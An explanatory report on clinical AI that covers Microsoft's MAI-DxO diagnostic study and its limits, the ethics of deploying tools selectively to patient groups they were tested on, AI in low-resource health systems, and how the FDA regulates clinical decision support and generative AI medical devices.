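Microsoft's MAI-DxO tries to work out what is wrong with a patient, a much broader task than mammography. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of the system, published in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

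*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulation worked in an earlier version of the study. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. If either orders a test the original article did not report, this model makes up a plausible result. MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, including one who lists likely diagnoses, one who looks for evidence against the leading theory and one who objects to expensive tests of little value.

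One of the cases involved a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing a total of $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The same model working within MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Good questions can spare a patient needless tests as well as a wrong diagnosis.

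These scores do not show that hospitals are harming patients by leaving MAI-DxO unused. None of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives, whose harm must be weighed against the benefits of deployment. A system that is very good at finding rare diseases might look for them in every patient with a headache.

The comparison with physicians was also narrow. Nori and colleagues recruited generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist, and according to EconoTimes, the *Science* study did not include specialist teams either. The gap narrowed when physicians could use reference materials, and it was smaller still on the emergency cases. Nobody followed real patients to see whether a better diagnosis led to better treatment. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center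 in Boston but has not given a start date.

Other studies support a limited use for now. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a separate *Science* study in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases. It recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them prospectively. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider before reaching it. The case for using MAI-DxO is strongest for patients who are clearly ill and whom doctors have failed to diagnose, because they resemble the patients in the simulation and the alternative for them is often no diagnosis.

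### When a tool works better for some patients than for others

A diagnostic AI can improve average results while harming one group of patients. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises sensitivity from 75% to 82% for 90% of patients but lowers it to 62% for the rest. If the disease is equally common in both groups, overall sensitivity still rises to 80%.

In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) consider what developers should do when a tool works poorly for patients who were scarce in its training data. Delayed deployment means waiting until the tool works well for everyone. Expedited deployment means releasing it to everyone as long as it works well for most. Selective deployment means releasing it only for the groups in which it is known to work well, while the others continue to receive ordinary care.

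The clearest case Vandersluis and Savulescu give is a University of Cambridge program that predicts how women with breast cancer will do under different treatments. The researchers built it with data from almost a million women, and no men. Only about one man gets breast cancer for every 100 women who do, and the disease differs enough between the sexes that data from women are a poor guide to how men will do. They argue that the researchers were right to release the program for women only, because using it for men could have led to the wrong treatment, and delaying it would have denied help to many women without making any man better off.

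Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is a harder case. In the United States, about 30 light-skinned patients get it for every dark-skinned patient, but dark-skinned patients tend to be diagnosed later and do worse. Only 46 of the 16,530 images used to train the model behind DermAssist, a Google app for identifying skin conditions, showed the darkest skin type. Only one of the 4,146 images used to check the model did. Google said it had gathered more data before releasing the app in Europe in 2021, but there is no public evidence on how well it worked for dark-skinned users.

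Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore argue that if the app raises more false alarms for dark-skinned people but still gets more of them effective treatment, Google should offer it to everyone and state its accuracy for each group. If it does them more harm than good, they think Google should release it only to light-skinned people, explain why, and urgently collect the missing data. Meanwhile, dark-skinned patients should get easier and cheaper access to doctors.

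In the invented example, selective deployment gives an overall sensitivity of 81.3%, compared with 80% if everyone gets the tool. When a tool makes a group worse off, leaving that group out protects its members and also raises overall detection, so the hard choice is between selective deployment and delay.

Selective deployment can be criticized as unfair because it gives a new benefit first to people who are already better off. Past discrimination may also partly explain why the data are missing, since people with less access to health care and less trust in researchers appear in fewer studies. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that withholding the tool from everyone would only "level down", making some patients worse off and nobody better off. They draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that benefits to worse-off people matter more but can still be outweighed by large enough benefits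 to others.

That reply works if the data gap is permanent, but companies can choose to narrow it. If a firm can sell a version that serves only the majority, it has less reason to pay for the data that would serve everyone else. Delaying deployment might then benefit the excluded group by giving the firm a reason to collect that data sooner. Vandersluis and Savulescu recognise this problem and ask regulators to check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the company keeps to a timetable for ending it. They also point out that Google could presumably afford to collect representative images, while the Cambridge researchers had a small budget and were studying a disease that is rare in men. Without an enforceable timetable, the argument for selective deployment is much weaker for a company like Google.

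Selective deployment also requires a reliable way to tell who belongs to which group. A clinic can usually identify a patient's sex, but skin tone varies continuously, and a phone app depends on what users report or photograph. Software that detects unfamiliar cases is not yet dependable enough for high-stakes use. Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delaying deployment where exclusion would not work. They also limit their argument to conditions that are rare in the excluded group. Diabetes, for example, is common among dark-skinned people, so a developer would have little excuse for lacking the data.

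### Where doctors are scarce

The argument against withholding AI may seem strongest in places with very few doctors. Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, argues that denying AI to low- and middle-income countries will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving treatment. He cites a WHO estimate that the world is short 2.8 million physicians, and doubts that training will ever fill the gap. In many of these places, he writes, the choice is "between AI-assisted care and no care at all". The "Do Nothing" reference in the NOHARM benchmark poorly represented ordinary care at Stanford, but it is closer to the situation in a village without a clinic.

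Vota's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He relies partly on the 2025 version of Microsoft's study, in which American and British physicians attempted rare cases without looking anything up. The randomized trial at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya is more relevant, but the AI tool there improved treatment plans without clearly improving patients' recovery. Vota says that AI cannot replace the human side of care and wants health workers to stay in charge of explaining and supporting treatment. A reader, Chris Zielinski, asked in reply what staff time AI would save if a physician had to be present whenever anyone used it. MASAI shows that AI can save a lot of reading time while radiologists remain responsible, but that is little help to a district with no radiologist.

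A stronger reply to Vota is that a health ministry with money to spend should compare the AI tool with the best other use of that money, not with "no care at all", and should count only the care that patients can reach. Suppose a tool would find 200 more people with tuberculosis in a district that has the staff and drugs to treat only 80 of them. Spending the same money on nurses and drugs would do more good if it got 120 already diagnosed patients treated.

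This reply is weaker when the software is nearly free. Nori and colleagues estimated that running the model cost about 15 cents per case, which would pay for very little nursing. But even a version of MAI-DxO designed to save money ordered tests costing about $2,400 per case at American prices, and many rural clinics could not provide those tests even if they had the money. The case for deployment is much stronger for a tool that reads chest X-rays in a district that already has an X-ray machine and a supply of tuberculosis drugs. If the tool has also proved accurate on patients like those in the district, a ministry that refuses it would need to name a better use for the money.

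## How the FDA decides what clinical AI must prove

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how much evidence a company must have before it sells a clinical AI product, and how much it can collect afterwards. Requiring more evidence before sale keeps more bad products away from patients, but it also delays good ones.

### Which software counts as a medical device

The FDA's authority depends on whether a product is a medical device. The legal definition covers AI intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA usually does not regulate software for scheduling, billing or general wellness. Because the definition depends on intended use, the same language model can be part of a device in one product and not in another. A chatbot sold for general conversation is not necessarily a device, even if many people ask it about their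 symptoms.

Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excludes some clinical decision support. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
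- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Without FDA authorization, a company could sell doctors a program that reads a patient's record, suggests several drugs for high blood pressure, and shows the guideline behind each suggestion. The program would count as a medical device if it also read heart scans, advised patients directly, or did not show doctors the basis for its suggestions.

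The exclusion relies on doctors to catch bad advice, but automation bias makes them less likely to do so. The earlier experiment with citations suggests that showing doctors the basis for a recommendation may worsen the problem.

The FDA at first interpreted the exclusion narrowly. Under its 2022 guidance, software could qualify if it offered a doctor a list of options, but not if it gave a single recommendation. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, objected that treating some AI tools built into electronic medical records as devices could conflict with what Congress had intended (Craven, 2025, *Gottlieb*).

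On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance without first inviting public comment. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The hypothetical program could therefore name one drug where it previously had to list several.

Some saw this as a loosening of oversight, while the law firm Covington saw no fundamental shift. Both views are defensible. The four criteria are still law, and software that reads scans or advises patients is still a device. But some companies can now skip a review they would have needed in 2025, and doctors may be less inclined to question a single answer than a list they have to choose from.

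The FDA can also withdraw this leniency, since it has only promised not to enforce the rules. In August 2026 the American Hospital Association asked the agency to make the leniency permanent.

### Clearance by comparison with an older product

If the company does add a feature that reads heart scans, it has a medical device and needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.

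A low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate can go through the De Novo pathway. A high-risk device normally needs premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

A 510(k) submission for software that reads scans often relies on tests on stored scans with known diagnoses. The company reports measures such as sensitivity and specificity, and sometimes compares how doctors read scans with and without the software. The company can often get clearance without showing that patients recover faster or live longer. The Swedish mammography trial went far beyond what 510(k) clearance usually requires.

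The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, most of which do not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Sources disagree about whether any do. MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to a product from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in December 2025. A language model handles the product's conversation with the patient, while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions under a clinician's supervision. The disagreement may be about whether the language model counts as the regulated part.

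Companies also change their software after clearance. A significant change ordinarily requires a new submission, which could discourage a company from fixing a known weakness. In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make and the tests the new version must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

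Recalls give some idea of how well this system works. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (about 6%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most involved products without reported clinical validation.

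The early recalls suggest that some companies could have found the problems before sale. But the study does not show that missing clinical tests caused the recalls. Many AI devices lack such tests, so many of the recalled devices would probably lack them too. A recall may also be only a software correction, and the figures do not include devices whose faults nobody has noticed.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

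The usual tests suit software that answers one narrow question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. A generative system can take almost any question and may word its answer differently each time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how to assess such products.

The FDA's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates that formal policy could be months or years away. After publishing a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA took years to issue the main guidance.

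The FDA suggests judging a product's risk on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, in four levels: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be, from limited to severe.

Innolitics describes two FDA examples that show why the agency uses both scales. An app that tells someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department only gives advice, but a wrong answer could be fatal. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat acts fully independently, but its mistakes would usually do less harm. Software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself would rank high on both scales, because these drugs can cause fatal bleeding.

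*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the scales to an existing international standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this view, an error is more likely to reach the patient when the AI is more independent. That is plausible, but because of automation bias, a clinician's supervision may reduce this probability less than the scale implies.

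The FDA would look at what software does in practice, so adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would not turn an instruction into information. The agency would also consider how a long conversation might drift from general facts to instructions. It might rate products for patients as riskier because patients often cannot check the answer.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering two kinds of harm from software that advises people whether to seek care. Sending too few people to hospital delays treatment they need, while sending too many causes anxiety and unnecessary care, and may eventually teach people to ignore the advice. Counting both harms would prevent a company from making its product look safe by sending everyone to the emergency department. This fits the reading of "first, do no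 harm" that weighs errors of omission against errors of commission.

Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how much evidence it would expect at each point on the two scales, or how the scales relate to the existing risk classes. A company could place its product correctly on both scales and still not know which studies to run.

### Testing software as medicine tests doctors

Medical schools and licensing bodies test doctors on a sample of knowledge and skills rather than on every case they might see, and new doctors then work under supervision. The FDA is considering a similar approach, which it calls competency-based, for generative AI.

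A company would begin with benchmarking, running the software on many test cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten areas to test and would choose among them based on the product's use and risk. These areas include recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses, and performing equally well for patients with different accents or levels of literacy. Software that can carry out tasks by itself would also need human approval before doing anything irreversible.

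The company would have to test the finished product as patients or doctors would use it. A good score for the underlying language model would not be enough, since a company can change a model's behaviour by giving it different instructions or connecting it to other software. The judges should be independent of both the company and the model's developer. Another language model could serve as a judge if it were equally independent, as one did in the NOHARM benchmark.

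Benchmarks may not reveal how a product performs in real care, so the FDA describes five further methods, which it calls clinical confirmation:

| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The software answers questions about past patients |
| Shadow deployment | The software runs during real care, but its output does not affect treatment |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients and talk to the software |
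| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the software's answers on real cases |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow new patients, sometimes in a randomized trial |

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every product, which makes sense for an app that suggests a cream for poison ivy. For riskier products, the other four methods leave a serious gap because none measures what happens to patients when people act on the software's advice. At Penda Health's clinics, for example, shadow deployment or a panel of clinicians could have found the better treatment plans, but neither could have tested whether patients benefited.

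The comparison with doctors has limits too, because a licensing exam samples the knowledge of people who have also spent years treating patients under supervision. Software that passes the same exam may still fail on a simple case that almost any doctor would handle. Benchmarking can reduce this risk by repeating questions in different words, but it cannot cover everything patients might type.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The FDA regulates products, while the states license doctors, so software that diagnoses and prescribes by itself could come under both systems or neither.

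### Less proof before sale, closer monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI product before sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company could repeat the original benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for signs that performance is getting worse. WHO's 2021 guidance also called for continued measurement after release, but only in addition to proof of safety.

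Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring, it says, covers later versions and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has lobbied the FDA for this change since 2024 and would gain business from it, but the argument has some force because the developer of a language model may update it without the device maker's involvement, and a study done before sale cannot test later updates.

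Monitoring is much better at finding common errors than rare ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use a product 100,000 times a month, that it makes a dangerous mistake once in every 5,000 uses, and that clinicians review a random 1% of conversations. The product then makes 20 dangerous mistakes a month, but the chance that the reviewers see even one of them is only about 18%:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

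On average, the product would make 100 such mistakes over five months before reviewers saw one. Reviewing 10% of conversations would cut that to ten mistakes over about two weeks, at ten times the cost. Both estimates assume that reviewers recognise every mistake in the conversations they read, including omissions.

The trade is therefore most reasonable when mistakes are mild or quickly noticed and the company can switch the product off. It is hard to justify for software whose rare mistakes are fatal, since the first patients would face a risk that a larger study might have revealed. Monitoring also protects patients only if someone is required to act on the results. Lenz notes that the FDA may need new legal powers for some of these ideas, and that it has accepted a similar trade in principle for other devices but has been reluctant to use it.

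### What the comments ask for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Much of the disagreement depends on whether people worry more about releasing a bad product or delaying a good one.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) puts more weight on the harm delay could cause. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, warns that a poorly designed regulatory system could keep useful tools from patients, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead. It supports using the two scales to think about risk but wants objective criteria and worked examples.

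The Chamber also worries about sharp boundaries between risk categories. If a small difference in wording brought much heavier requirements, companies might design products to avoid the boundary without making them safer. For example, a firm might replace "go to hospital now" with "chest pain can be serious". This is a good reason to increase requirements gradually as risk rises. It also objects to treating products for patients as riskier by default, since an app that prepares someone for a future appointment is very different from one that tells them to change their medication today.

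Gottlieb also worries more about delay. He has objected to the FDA's earlier policy on decision support and proposed a separate framework for academic medical centres. These hospitals often have specialists and data scientists who can test a tool on their own patients, so it is reasonable to allow them more freedom. But a tool that works there may do worse in a small rural hospital with different patients and nobody to check it.

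Some evidence suggests that American patients get new tools later. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States. Its writers have ties to Harrison.ai, a company whose petition for an easier route the FDA rejected. These figures don't show how many of the missing devices work well, so we can't use them to determine how much harm the delay has caused.

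Patient groups have focused more on bad products, though their clearest statements come from an earlier FDA consultation in 2025 on monitoring AI devices. The National Health Council, whose members include many patient organisations, asked the FDA to prioritise safety, consistent performance and public trust. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, while device companies opposed new requirements. These comments do not show that patients would accept less testing before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards.

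The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions on its own. Under that policy, even software that had passed every FDA test would need a physician's oversight.

### Who is responsible for an error

Hospitals and doctors also fear being held responsible for faults they cannot see. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing them want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argue that the companies making these devices are best equipped to evaluate them. This position mainly concerns bad products, but the AHA's request on single recommendations shows that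 hospitals also want easy access to low-risk tools.

The argument is strong for faults in the software itself. A developer knows far more than a hospital about the data behind a model and can test each new version. The device maker often lacks this information too, because it has licensed the model from another company. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential details, which device makers could then refer to in their submissions. But developers have little incentive to disclose a model's weaknesses, and a voluntary system may leave out the models the FDA most needs to know about.

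Hospitals control other sources of error. They choose which patients a tool is used for, train the staff and decide what happens when someone ignores a warning. At Penda, for example, the tool's effect grew after coaching began. If developers had all the responsibility, hospitals would have less reason to do this work or check whether a tool suits their patients.

The doctor's share of the responsibility is harder to settle. The AMA wants physicians to keep the final say, which makes it difficult to excuse them entirely when they approve bad advice. But a doctor who has two minutes to review a confident, well-referenced answer may have little chance of finding the mistake. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the AMA published a framework in late October for dividing responsibility among the parties. The FDA can require a maker to test and monitor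 its device, but it does not regulate how doctors practise, and state law governs most malpractice claims. Courts may therefore have to decide who pays for an injury before the FDA has settled what the maker should have proved about the product.
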